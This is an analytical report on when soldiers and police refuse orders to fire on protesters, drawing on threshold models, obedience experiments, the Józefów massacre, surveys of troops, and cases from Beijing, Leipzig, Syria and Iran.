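In a real operation, few people are as hard to replace as the commander or a storekeeper with the only key to the ammunition. If ten armed officers are enough to clear the road, the order fails only when at least thirty-one of the forty officers refuse, which almost never happens if each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing. Refusal is therefore more likely to stop an order when it comes from people who are hard to replace. These people are often senior and may owe their positions to the president.

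A president also doesn't choose his ten people at random. If he picks people who each have only a 1% chance of refusing, the order fails about 10% of the time, even if he can't replace anyone who refuses. Choosing carefully beforehand works as well for him as keeping a reserve for every post, and rulers have many ways of securing loyalty.

People's refusals are not independent of one another either, since all ten are reacting to the same order. Suppose one order in five is so shocking that each person has an even chance of refusing it, and nobody ever refuses the other four. Each person still refuses one order in ten on average. Without replacements, an order now fails only 20% of the time instead of 65%, because the refusals are concentrated on the same few orders. With one replacement per post, it fails 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as it would if refusals were independent. Replacements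 barely help the president here because they are as shocked by the order as the people they replace.

Judge Halevi's black flag suggests that refusals do cluster in this way. If he was right about how people react, refusal would rarely interfere with ordinary orders, but a ruler who gave a monstrous order would find the refusals hard to get round. But if the officers have all heard the same false story about a gunman behind the banner, they may all comply.

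### Who goes first

The calculation also assumes that the ten people decide independently. Officers in a line can see who has lowered his rifle, and a man who would never refuse alone might refuse after nineteen others have. Sociologists study such situations with threshold models. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group he would have to see act before he acted too. At that point, he begins to see more benefits than drawbacks in joining.

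Granovetter's main example was a riot, and he suggested strikes as another use. He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then considered an almost identical crowd, in which a person with threshold 2 replaces the one with threshold 1. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter.

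The rule behind this is short. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has acted by round *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *x*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

If 60% have acted, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have acted by the next round. The process stops when a round adds nobody new.

The same reasoning applies to the police line. If the forty officers have thresholds from 0 to 39, one officer lowering his rifle leads all the others to lower theirs. If the commander happens to replace the officer whose threshold is 1 with one whose threshold is 2, only one officer refuses and the other thirty-nine shoot. Sharp wrote that disobedience thwarts a ruler's will in proportion partly to the number of people who disobey. With thresholds, the effect can be much larger or smaller than proportional.

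*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a more frustrating case, in which everyone in a group has a threshold of 1. They all strongly want to act, but each waits for someone else to begin. Forty officers who wanted to refuse but had this threshold would shoot, and an observer would probably conclude that they were loyal. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does. If one officer lowered his rifle for any reason, even a jammed bolt that the others mistook for refusal, the other thirty-nine would refuse too.

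A refusal can change other officers' minds only if they notice it. *Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel, 2025), a review of research on disobedience among soldiers and police who face nonviolent movements, describes refusals that range from covert to overt and from individual to collective. Officers may stand by during a protest they have orders to disperse, leave the force, or publicly support the protesters. An officer who aims to miss hides his refusal from his colleagues as well as his superiors, so he may spare his target but does little to persuade anyone else.

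Real people are also less exact than Granovetter's. Macy and Evtushenko reran his model on a computer with a little randomness in each decision, so that a person sometimes acts before the group reaches his threshold and sometimes fails to act after it has. The chance that he acts is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *T* is his threshold and *L* is the level of participation so far, both in per cent, and a smaller *m* means more randomness. With *m* at 0.2, one of their settings, a person whose threshold is one point above the current level has a 45% chance of acting in the next round. The missing person in Granovetter's second crowd therefore matters much less, because somebody is likely to jump the gap. Macy and Evtushenko found that outcomes became more predictable as a result, and that groups with too few people willing to start could sometimes start by chance. They suggest that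 this may explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The agents are artificial, and the effects were much stronger in large groups than in small ones. A refusal that starts by chance also needs time to spread. During a two-day blockade, officers can watch one another, talk at night and see that a neighbouring unit has stayed in its barracks, but they have only a second or two once the commander shouts "fire". Shooting can spread too, since a nervous officer who fires early may lead others who were waiting to see what happened to fire as well.

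Officers' expectations of each other can matter before any of them acts. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* uses game theory to argue that once dissent has grown strong enough, repression becomes a coordination game among the leader's agents, in which each agent's best choice depends on what he thinks the others will do.

Suppose an officer who refuses alone gets ten years in prison, and one who refuses along with most of the others gets nothing. An officer who obeys while most of the others refuse gets five years under the next government, and one who obeys along with the rest goes free. Let *q* be an officer's estimate of the chance that most of the others will refuse. He then expects to lose 10 × (1 − *q*) years by refusing and 5 × *q* years by obeying, so refusing is safer only if *q* is above about 67%. If his conscience would also lead him to accept two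 years in prison to avoid shooting unarmed people, he needs less confidence in his colleagues and will refuse once *q* is above about 53%.

The president can make the same estimate. If he thinks the officers expect each other to refuse, he has reason not to give the order, since an open refusal would show everyone how little support he has. Refusals that he foresees may save more lives than any other kind, but they don't appear in counts of disobeyed orders because he never gives the order.

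## How often soldiers and police refuse

So far, this report has used invented figures for how likely an officer is to refuse. Real figures exist, but they measure different things. Psychologists have ordered volunteers to hurt strangers, historians have reconstructed what policemen did when their commander let them choose, and survey researchers have asked soldiers what they would do. The share of people who refused, or said they would, ranges from almost nobody to nine in ten.

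### Orders to hurt a stranger

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known obedience experiments in the early 1960s. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men and told them they were helping with a study of memory. Each man was told to test a "learner" strapped into a chair in the next room and to shock him after every mistake, raising the voltage one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Whenever a volunteer balked, the experimenter used four set prompts in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

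In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, 26 of the 40 men gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. The other 14 refused to continue, but none of them before 300 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered. They kept their $4.50 fee whether or not they refused.

Critics doubt that all the men believed the shocks were real. Anyone who guessed that they were fake was not obeying an order to hurt somebody, so Milgram's figure may overstate how readily people obey such orders. Defenders cite the men's trembling as evidence that they believed. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar answers that people can show physical signs of stress even when a set-up is obviously fake.

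Psychologists also disagree about why the men obeyed. Milgram thought that people under orders shift responsibility onto the authority. *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review in Lawfare, objects that Milgram had no independent evidence of this shift, and that the shift cannot explain why other people in the same situation refused. Another theory is that the volunteers wanted to help science. Caspar replies that they would have wanted this in every version of the experiment, yet obedience was much lower in some versions. A later experiment with real shocks, *The effect of experimenter identification on disobedience*, found that identifying with the experimenter did not change how often volunteers refused.

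Ethics boards discouraged other researchers from repeating the experiment in full. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped at 150 volts, where the learner in a later version of Milgram's experiment first protested strongly. In that version, 33 of the 40 men went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the end. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, 70% of the replication's participants obeyed up to 150 volts. If 79% of those who obeyed had also continued to the end, about 55% of all participants would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65% in Milgram's experiment. This estimate assumes that people who pass 150 volts now are as likely to continue as they were in the 1960s.

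Caspar's volunteers were even more obedient. In her earlier studies, only 27 of about 800 people disobeyed her, and six of those were not trying to spare anyone.

Caspar changed the design because refusal can't be studied if hardly anyone refuses. She recruited 180 volunteers in pairs, who took turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. Each volunteer heard 64 orders through headphones to shock the other person, and watched that person's hand twitch on a screen. This time 108 of them said they had deliberately disobeyed. Volunteers refused 43% of the orders on average when Caspar gave no reason for them, but only 20% when she gave a scientific pretext about muscle activity. Paying them five cents per shock lowered refusal from 45% to 25%. A government ordering police to clear a road can give them better reasons and more money than Caspar gave her volunteers.

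Groups of people given the same orders can also behave very differently. Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, tested students of Rwandan descent born after the 1994 genocide. The 72 students tested in Rwanda refused less than 4% of the orders to shock, while the 72 tested in Belgium refused 36%. In both countries, students who felt more responsible for their actions refused more often. This gives some support to Milgram's idea about responsibility, but it is only a correlation.

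Older Rwandans refused far more often than the students in Rwanda. Ghent University's *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed* (2026) describes an experiment with people who had killed, stood by or rescued others in the 1994 genocide. More than half disobeyed orders to take money from another person. Rescuers responded more strongly to other people's sadness, and this stronger response was associated with more frequent refusal. Taking money differs from giving a shock, so the difference in refusal between the age groups may be smaller than it looks.

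Military cadets were somewhat less likely than civilians to refuse. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) gave similar orders to 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians while scanning their brains. In one of the two runs, 62% of the cadets and 75% of the civilians refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock; in the other, 66% and 71% did. The cadets varied despite their training to obey, and six refused more than nine orders in ten.

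None of these experiments tested serving police officers, and none can show how many of the forty officers facing the crowd would refuse to fire. Caspar's volunteers gave a mild shock to someone who had agreed to it, and nobody would have punished them for refusing. Firing on a crowd does much more harm, and an officer who refuses takes a much greater risk.

### The offer at Józefów

In one massacre in occupied Poland, a police commander openly allowed his men to refuse. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed it in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements that members of the unit gave to West German investigators in the 1960s. On 13 July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, surrounded the village of Józefów. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to send the Jewish men of working age to a camp and to have the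 women, children and old people shot. Trapp, visibly distressed, explained the task and then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp cut the captain off, and ten or twelve others then stepped out too. In all, about one man in forty stepped out. The battalion shot some 1,500 people that day.

More of the men quietly avoided some or all of the killing. Some lingered over searching houses or kept out of sight, and others shot a few people and then asked their sergeants for different work. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting in these ways, so at least 80% kept shooting until the end. The evasion did not stop the massacre, because the battalion had enough other men to finish it.

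Browning gave several reasons why so few stepped out. Trapp's sudden offer gave the men little time to think. Anyone who accepted it left his share of the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak in front of them. Browning thought this pressure to conform, together with deference to authority, careerism and wartime propaganda, could turn ordinary men into killers.

Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and reached a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men killed because they shared a German antisemitism in which the Jews had to be eliminated, and thought that what they were doing was right. His best evidence is Trapp's offer, since the men who stayed could have stepped out and so cannot say that anyone forced them. Browning had described how shaken the men were afterwards, but Goldhagen replied that they were disgusted by the gore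 rather than opposed to the murder.

The two historians also disagreed about how to use the men's statements. Goldhagen discounted claims of reluctance unless other evidence supported them, because the men had an obvious motive to make them. Browning answered that anyone who removes most of the evidence of reluctance will inevitably find willing killers. The number who stepped out does not show how many of the others approved of the killing, because men who approved and men who were ashamed to leave their comrades would both have stayed in line.

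If Browning is right, more time to think and a few more men willing to refuse first might have led many others to refuse. On Goldhagen's view, most of the men did not want to refuse, so making it easier would have changed little. Refusal would then give the least protection to people whom a ruler has taught his police to hate.

### What soldiers say they would do

A recent survey suggests that most American troops know they should refuse some orders. In June 2025, only 9% of 818 active-duty troops surveyed said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know and 2% had no comment (The Conversation, *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, 2025). UMass Amherst (2025), whose Human Security Lab ran the survey, reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them.

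Fewer of them, between a third and a half, said they would disobey a specific order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Orders to shoot civilians or torture prisoners are about as clearly unlawful as orders get, yet at least half of these troops did not say they would refuse them.

Changes to the questionnaire also changed the answers. When the question about the nuclear bomb came first, 69% of respondents said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about manifestly unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. The 13-point difference from question order suggests that many respondents had probably not made up their minds, and a commander's briefing could move them back toward obeying.

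People are also poor judges of how they would behave. For *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) asked 40 adults to predict what they would do in his experiment. All 40 said they would defy the experimenter, on average after about 135 volts, but 26 of the 40 people who took part gave the highest shock. The psychiatrists in Milgram's essay *The Perils of Obedience* did no better at predicting other people's behavior, expecting about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock.

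A survey leaves out most of what makes refusing hard. The respondent faces no superior, risks nothing by his answer, and can often tell from the question that the order is wrong. An officer who has just heard that there is a gunman behind the banner cannot tell whether his order is wrong. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes a column in which Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. Surveys could also underestimate refusal, since a soldier who says he would obey may find that he cannot shoot people once he sees them.

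Officers seem sympathetic to the idea of refusing. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation?* reports an anonymous survey of 221 senior officers at three US war colleges. Most thought that officers should use their own moral judgement when necessary, which is more discretion than Huntington would have allowed them.

Messages from politicians may also affect whether troops refuse unlawful orders. Oberfield (2026), in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, found that a pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made service members more willing to disobey such orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders (Carpenter and Santoso, *Just follow orders or obey the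 law?*). Oberfield's result does not show that a message from only one party would work.

These surveys concern orders. For routine abuse, soldiers' willingness to report a colleague matters more. In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) surveyed more than 1,300 soldiers and over 400 Marines in Iraq. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines agreed that they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, states that the rest, up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines, would not report such a colleague. That wording is too strong, because respondents who did not agree may have been undecided.

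Ethics training may make soldiers more willing to report abuse. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Christopher Warner and colleagues studied an American infantry brigade in Iraq whose leaders showed film clips to their troops and discussed them. Before the training, 36% of the soldiers surveyed said they would report a colleague for mistreating a non-combatant. Three months afterwards, 59% of a new sample from the brigade said they would. The share who admitted to unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5%.

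The study had no comparison brigade that went without the training, so some of the change could have come from events in Iraq during those months, or from soldiers learning which answers their leaders wanted to hear. After the training, about four soldiers in ten still did not say they would report the mistreatment.

### What makes people more likely to refuse

The number of people who refused varied greatly across the many versions of Milgram's experiment. The table combines figures from the two journal articles, a W. W. Norton textbook page titled "Obedience to Authority", and Milgram's 1974 book of the same name.

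| Version of Milgram's experiment | Refused before the end, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 14 |
| Learner in the next room, volunteer hears his protests | 15 |
| Learner in the same room | 24 |
| Volunteer must hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 28 |
| Two other "teachers" obey throughout | 11 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse | 36 |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, hearing the victim from another room made almost no difference to how many participants refused. More refused when he was in the same room, and about twice as many refused when they had to touch him as when he was in another room. At Józefów, the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot people at point-blank range, and most of those who asked to stop told investigators that they had been physically revolted. In the battalion's later operations, auxiliaries did much of the shooting,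 or the policemen loaded people onto trains to a death camp they did not have to see. Browning found that the men coped much more easily with this work. Commanders can therefore reduce refusals by putting more distance between their men and the victims.

Seeing others refuse made the biggest difference. In the last version in the table, Milgram sat each volunteer with two accomplices who posed as fellow teachers. One quit after 150 volts and the other after 210. By the time the next shock was due, 25 of the 40 volunteers had also stopped, compared with 8 at the same point when volunteers worked alone. Of the 36 who eventually defied the experimenter, 27 said they would have stopped without the accomplices' example, but only 14 of 40 stopped when volunteers worked alone.

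Burger's replication seems to contradict this. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that a defiant accomplice did not significantly reduce obedience. But Burger used one accomplice where Milgram used two, and he ended the experiment at 150 volts. In Milgram's version, only 4 of the 40 volunteers had stopped by then, fewer than the 7 who had when working alone. The effect appeared later, after the volunteers had watched people walk out and heard more of the learner's protests, so Burger's experiment ended too early to detect a similar effect.

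An effect of this size would matter a great deal in the police line, where at least 31 of the 40 officers had to refuse before the order failed. If each officer independently has a 35% chance of refusing, the rate among Milgram's lone volunteers, the chance that at least 31 refuse is less than one in a million. If two have already refused and each of the other 38 independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that the order fails is above 99%. Real officers would not match either figure, and the other 38 would also see many officers who had not refused. But the calculation shows how the first two refusals could decide whether the order fails.

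The Conversation cites research on real cases by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that when some troops disobeyed illegal orders, others found it easier to do the same. She also found that open refusals were the most effective. Many troops in the 2025 survey, however, had quieter methods in mind, such as asking questions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill".

Telling participants that they may refuse has had mixed results. In pilot tests by Tricoche and colleagues, nobody in the scanner disobeyed, apparently because people thought refusing would spoil the study. The researchers then told participants that they were not obliged to follow the instructions, and every cadet in the main experiment refused at least once. But when Caspar and colleagues told some of their Rwandan participants that they were free to decide, it made no clear difference. Nobody had pressed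 those participants to obey, so permission may matter most to people who believe that refusing would let somebody down.

Being free to choose at one point can even make people more obedient at another. Among Caspar's volunteers who received both a reason and money, 13 of 30 disobeyed when they only took orders. Only 8 of 30 disobeyed orders when another part of the session let them choose whether to shock the other person. Several said they had obeyed because they could spare the person in the free-choice part.

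Fear of punishment cannot explain most of the obedience in these experiments, since nobody faced any. It was also a weaker reason to obey in Nazi Germany than many people assume. In *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), the historian David Kitterman examined 85 documented cases of Germans who refused to execute civilians or prisoners. He found no case in which the authorities put someone to death for refusing, and more than half of those who refused suffered no harm. Others received reprimands, transfers or threats. A police lieutenant named Hornig, one of those who fared worst, ended up in Buchenwald concentration camp. He had also told his men that the law allowed them to refuse.

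Kitterman's cases are the ones that left a record, so they may not be typical. But defendants in the post-war trials regularly claimed that they would have been shot for refusing, and their lawyers had every reason to look for a case where this had happened. Browning notes that none of them ever documented one. The same regime executed thousands of its soldiers for desertion, so its leniency towards men who would not shoot civilians did not extend to disobedience in general.

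However, soldiers decide based on the punishment they expect, and many Germans may have believed they would be killed for refusing. The men at Józefów had much less reason to believe this. Trapp had made the offer himself and, in front of the whole battalion, had protected the first man who accepted it, yet only about a dozen stepped out.

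## Whether refusal stops a crackdown

Refusal is more likely to stop a crackdown on mass protest than it was to stop the massacre at Józefów, because some soldiers may have relatives in the crowd and whole units sometimes refuse together. When units refuse, they may save protesters' lives and may also bring down the ruler. Most statistical research measures only whether the ruler fell, because that is easier to count than massacres that were prevented.

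### Defection and the success of protest movements

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

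They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, so ordinary desertions did not qualify. Across 94 nonviolent campaigns, defection made success about 46 times more likely relative to failure. Across 173 violent campaigns, the estimated effect was only about twofold and was not statistically significant.

The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds, so it sounds larger than a ratio of probabilities would. Suppose that without defection one campaign succeeds for every two that fail, a success rate of 33% if partial successes are ignored. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure, or 96%. E-International Relations' review of the two researchers' 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports that defection raised the probability of success by 60 per cent. If that means 60 percentage points, it fits this example well. If it means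 a proportional increase, success would rise only from 33% to 53%, and the book's estimate is far smaller than the figure of 46 implies.

Protesters could also win without the army changing sides. Defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the others, Stephan and Chenoweth suggest, civilian officials may have changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. They had also expected nonviolent movements to be better than violent ones at provoking defection, but found no significant difference.

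### Leaving a ruler who is already losing

Soldiers may abandon a ruler because he is about to fall. An officer who expects a new government next month has less to fear from the current government's courts and more from a later murder charge. Defection and the ruler's fall would then be correlated even if defection had no effect.

Rulers may fall more often when armies defect even if defection has no effect. Suppose 100 rulers face mass protests. Whatever the army does, fifty will fall because the state is bankrupt or their own party has deserted them, and the other fifty will survive. Officers can roughly tell which is which, so armies defect from 40 of the doomed rulers and 10 of the safe ones. Rulers then fall in 40 of the 50 cases with defection (80%) and in 10 of the 50 without it (20%). Defection would look decisive to a researcher who knew only which armies had defected and which rulers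 had fallen.

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation because it does not track the order of events. They counted defections at any time up to the end of a campaign, so an army that left on the ruler's last day counts the same as one that refused his first order to fire. Defection is also common in the movements that attract researchers. Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a set of notes on the 2011 book, reports defection in 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns. Size could explain both the defections and the campaigns' success, since a very large crowd frightens both soldiers and ministers.

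Defection can still save lives. A ruler who would probably have fallen within a year may fall within a week if his army leaves him, and the protesters he would have killed in the meantime survive.

### Forty armies and what they did

One way to reduce the problem is to look at how an army first responded. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, did this for 40 crises between 1946 and 2014. They chose cases of what they call the "dictator's endgame", in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demanded that an authoritarian ruler step down, the police could not contain it, and the ruler could not stay in power without the army.

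They distinguish three responses. In repression, the army uses organised, large-scale violence against the protesters. In a loyalty shift, it declines and either stays in its barracks or openly supports the opposition. In a coup, it tries to remove the ruler and take power itself. The table counts the outcomes in their list of cases.

| Army's first response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy five years later |
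|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 (63%) | 5 (26%) | 5 (26%) |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) | 12 (80%) |
| Coup | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) | 1 of the 5 with data |

Most rulers fell even when their armies fired. In Poland in 1970, the army and police bloodily put down a shipyard workers' uprising, and the party leader's colleagues then pushed him out. In Thailand in 1992, soldiers attacked the demonstrators, but the palace made the ruling general step down. Rulers fell 24 percentage points more often after a loyalty shift, but with only 34 cases across the two groups, that difference could easily be due to chance.

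The difference in later outcomes is much larger. Countries where the army stepped aside were about three times as likely to be democracies five years later as countries where it fired. Part of this may come from existing differences between the countries, since an army willing to stay out of a political crisis may also be more willing to live under an elected government.

These figures understate how much refusal can help protesters, because a ruler who falls six months after a massacre counts the same as one who falls without a shot being fired. The sample also covers only protests that the police had already failed to stop. It therefore leaves out rulers who crushed a protest without calling in the army, and every ruler in it was already in serious trouble.

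### Generals and conscripts

Soldiers in the same army do not always respond to an uprising in the same way. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, studied how rank affected soldiers' choices during the 2011 uprisings in Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. In their classification, soldiers leave the regime by staying in barracks or going into exile, resist it by joining its opponents or attempting a coup, or remain loyal and use force.

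Their explanation takes the principal-agent reasoning that Feaver used for democracies and applies it twice, first to the ruler and his commanders and then to the commanders and their troops. Albrecht summarised the findings, which draw on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and witnesses, in the Washington Post article *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*. Senior commanders usually stay loyal at the start because they already belong to the elite, and few will give up a guaranteed reward for a small chance of a larger one while nobody knows how the uprising will end.

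Ordinary soldiers have less to lose than their commanders if the ruler falls, and they do the shooting and risk being shot. They are also less free to act on what they want, because their commanders watch them. Albrecht and Ohl found that soldiers obey most reliably when commanders can monitor and punish them.

In Bahrain, a small country where commanders could do both, almost everyone obeyed. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen waited until the protests had grown and then joined them. He had been losing influence, and the president's son looked likely to inherit power. His division followed him, partly because he paid their salaries directly. His men disobeyed the president by obeying their general, so a whole division changing sides may reflect one man's decision.

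When Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, ordered a violent crackdown in spring 2011, the top commanders stayed loyal, and overlapping security and intelligence services kept desertion low at first. As the conflict went on, the commanders lost some of their control over the lower ranks, and large numbers of soldiers joined the opposition or fled the country. These desertions weakened the army but left its command structure in place, and Assad could keep fighting with the remaining units.

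In Syria, refusal by many individuals did not stop the killing, and protests that had begun peacefully turned into a civil war. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, when an armed rebel offensive reached Damascus. Many of his remaining soldiers abandoned their posts, but by then he was plainly losing.

### Beijing and Leipzig, 1989

A ruler with enough time can replace even a senior commander who refuses an order. On 18 May 1989, as protesters filled the centre of Beijing, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, received an order to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city by 20 May. He refused to lead the operation.

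The main record of what Xu said comes from his court martial in 1990. A six-hour video of the trial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) by Human Rights in China, which also published an English transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). Xu was defending himself and had reason to play down his defiance. He disputed some of the words that witnesses attributed to him, but not that he had declined to take part.

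Xu told the court that he first asked what the "other weapons" in the order were, and learned that they included heavy machine guns. He then objected that the authorities should deal with a mass political movement mainly by political means. If they had to use force, the armed police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. In a war, he said, the battle lines were clear, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". When his superiors insisted that the order go through him, he replied that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

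Xu nevertheless telephoned the order to the 38th Army's political commissar, its senior party officer, and told him that he disagreed with it and would not command. He told the judges that the unit should carry out the order resolutely, but that he was personally unwilling to take part. His lawyer argued in mitigation that Xu had not obstructed the troops. Because he had passed the order on, his refusal removed one general from the operation and left the rest of it intact.

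More than two weeks passed between Xu's refusal and the killings in early June, which gave the leadership plenty of time to organise the crackdown without him. Soldiers with tanks killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around Tiananmen Square. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no whole unit joined them.

The prosecutor seemed to worry that the refusal would spread. He read out foreign news reports about it, along with leaflets from the square that called Xu a "Hero of Democracy", and treated the publicity as part of the harm. Xu had refused in a closed meeting, but once newspapers reported it, his example could reach other commanders.

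Four months after the killings, East Germany's leaders faced a similar choice. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, many fearing a crackdown like China's. Thousands of police, soldiers and members of workers' militias were waiting. Local officials saw how large the crowd was, received no clear instruction from Berlin, and told their forces to hold back, and the march ended peacefully.

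Leipzig is a weaker example of soldiers' refusal than it may appear, because the officials above the men on the street declined to order them to fire. The officials may have doubted that the men would obey, or that firing would work against so many people, and either doubt would have been enough to save the crowd. The regime was also dividing at the top. The party's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned later that month under pressure from colleagues who feared that his hard line would bring them all down.

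The army's own interests may help explain why it stayed in barracks. In *The “dictator’s endgame”*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer compared East Germany with Burma in 1988 and Sudan in 1985. They concluded that generals defend a ruler if their physical safety and income depend on his survival. According to a summary of the project by GIGA, the Hamburg research institute where Kuehn works, the ruler must convince his generals that loyalty will bring them money and influence, and that they will lose a great deal if they leave him.

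### Iran in January 2026

Iran's rulers had forces who were willing to fire on protesters. Protests over the collapsing currency began in late December 2025 and soon turned against the regime. The killing peaked on 8 and 9 January 2026. *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), by the Center for Human Rights in Iran, includes eyewitness accounts that security forces in provincial cities had explicit orders to shoot indiscriminately. Amnesty International identified the forces involved as the Revolutionary Guards, their Basij militia, the police and plain-clothes agents. They fired from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and torsos.

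Counts of the dead differ enormously, partly because the government cut off the internet:

- The government gave a total of 3,117, including members of the security forces, according to *2026 Iran massacres*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.
- Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran* counted only deaths that the group had verified directly or through two independent sources.
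- A human rights news agency cited in *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091.
- Iran International, an opposition outlet, reported more than 36,500 protesters killed in two nights.

Even by the lowest figure, the killings were a massacre, and they achieved what the government wanted in the short term. The authorities had regained control by 19 January.

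According to Iran International, the city government in Mashhad ordered firefighters to join the suppression, but many of them helped the protesters instead. The authorities arrested firefighters who had refused, and one who was helping protesters was shot dead. The firefighters may have saved some people, but the government could carry out the killings without them.

Iran's government could also call on its regular military, which rarely suppresses protests. A witness told Iran International that naval commandos opened fire in the northern city of Rasht after crowds approached the governor's office. The outlet reported that the army was acting on orders from the provincial security council. If the account is accurate, the regular forces in Rasht did not refuse, though they might have seemed likely to.

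Soldiers may have refused elsewhere without anyone outside hearing about it, since the blackout would have hidden quiet non-compliance especially well. It would also have kept units from learning of each other's refusals. But any such refusals were too few or too scattered to stop the killing.

### How rulers make refusal less likely

Rulers usually try to secure their soldiers' obedience before a crisis, many by choosing soldiers who have little in common with the likely protesters. Bahrain's Sunni royal family recruited Sunnis from abroad to police a mostly Shia country. In Syria, Assad filled sensitive posts with relatives and fellow Alawites, members of a religious minority. In South Korea, which has few ethnic divisions, two successive dictators favoured officers from their home province.

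A ruler can get a similar effect by sending in units from elsewhere. Their soldiers are less likely to recognise relatives in the crowd, and they can go home afterwards. When protests broke out in the South Korean city of Kwangju in 1980, the government sent troops from that same favoured province, and hundreds of people died in the clashes. In Iran in 2026, people in the Kurdish city of Sanandaj told the Center for Human Rights in Iran that the authorities had brought in militia fighters from Iraq.

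A ruler can use parallel forces to watch the army and to replace it if it refuses an order. Croissant and colleagues count a ruler as "counterbalancing" if he keeps at least one internal security organisation for this purpose. Rulers can also keep soldiers loyal by involving them in crimes. An officer who has tortured prisoners may face trial if the government changes, so he has a personal reason to defend it.

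The 40 crises allow a rough test of three of these methods. Croissant and colleagues report how often armies repressed protesters where each condition was present. Subtracting those figures from their totals shows how often armies did so where it was absent.

| Condition before the crisis | Army repressed where present | Army repressed where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Officers or soldiers selected for ethnic, regional or similar ties | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
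| Army with a record of serious human rights abuses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Parallel force to balance the army | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

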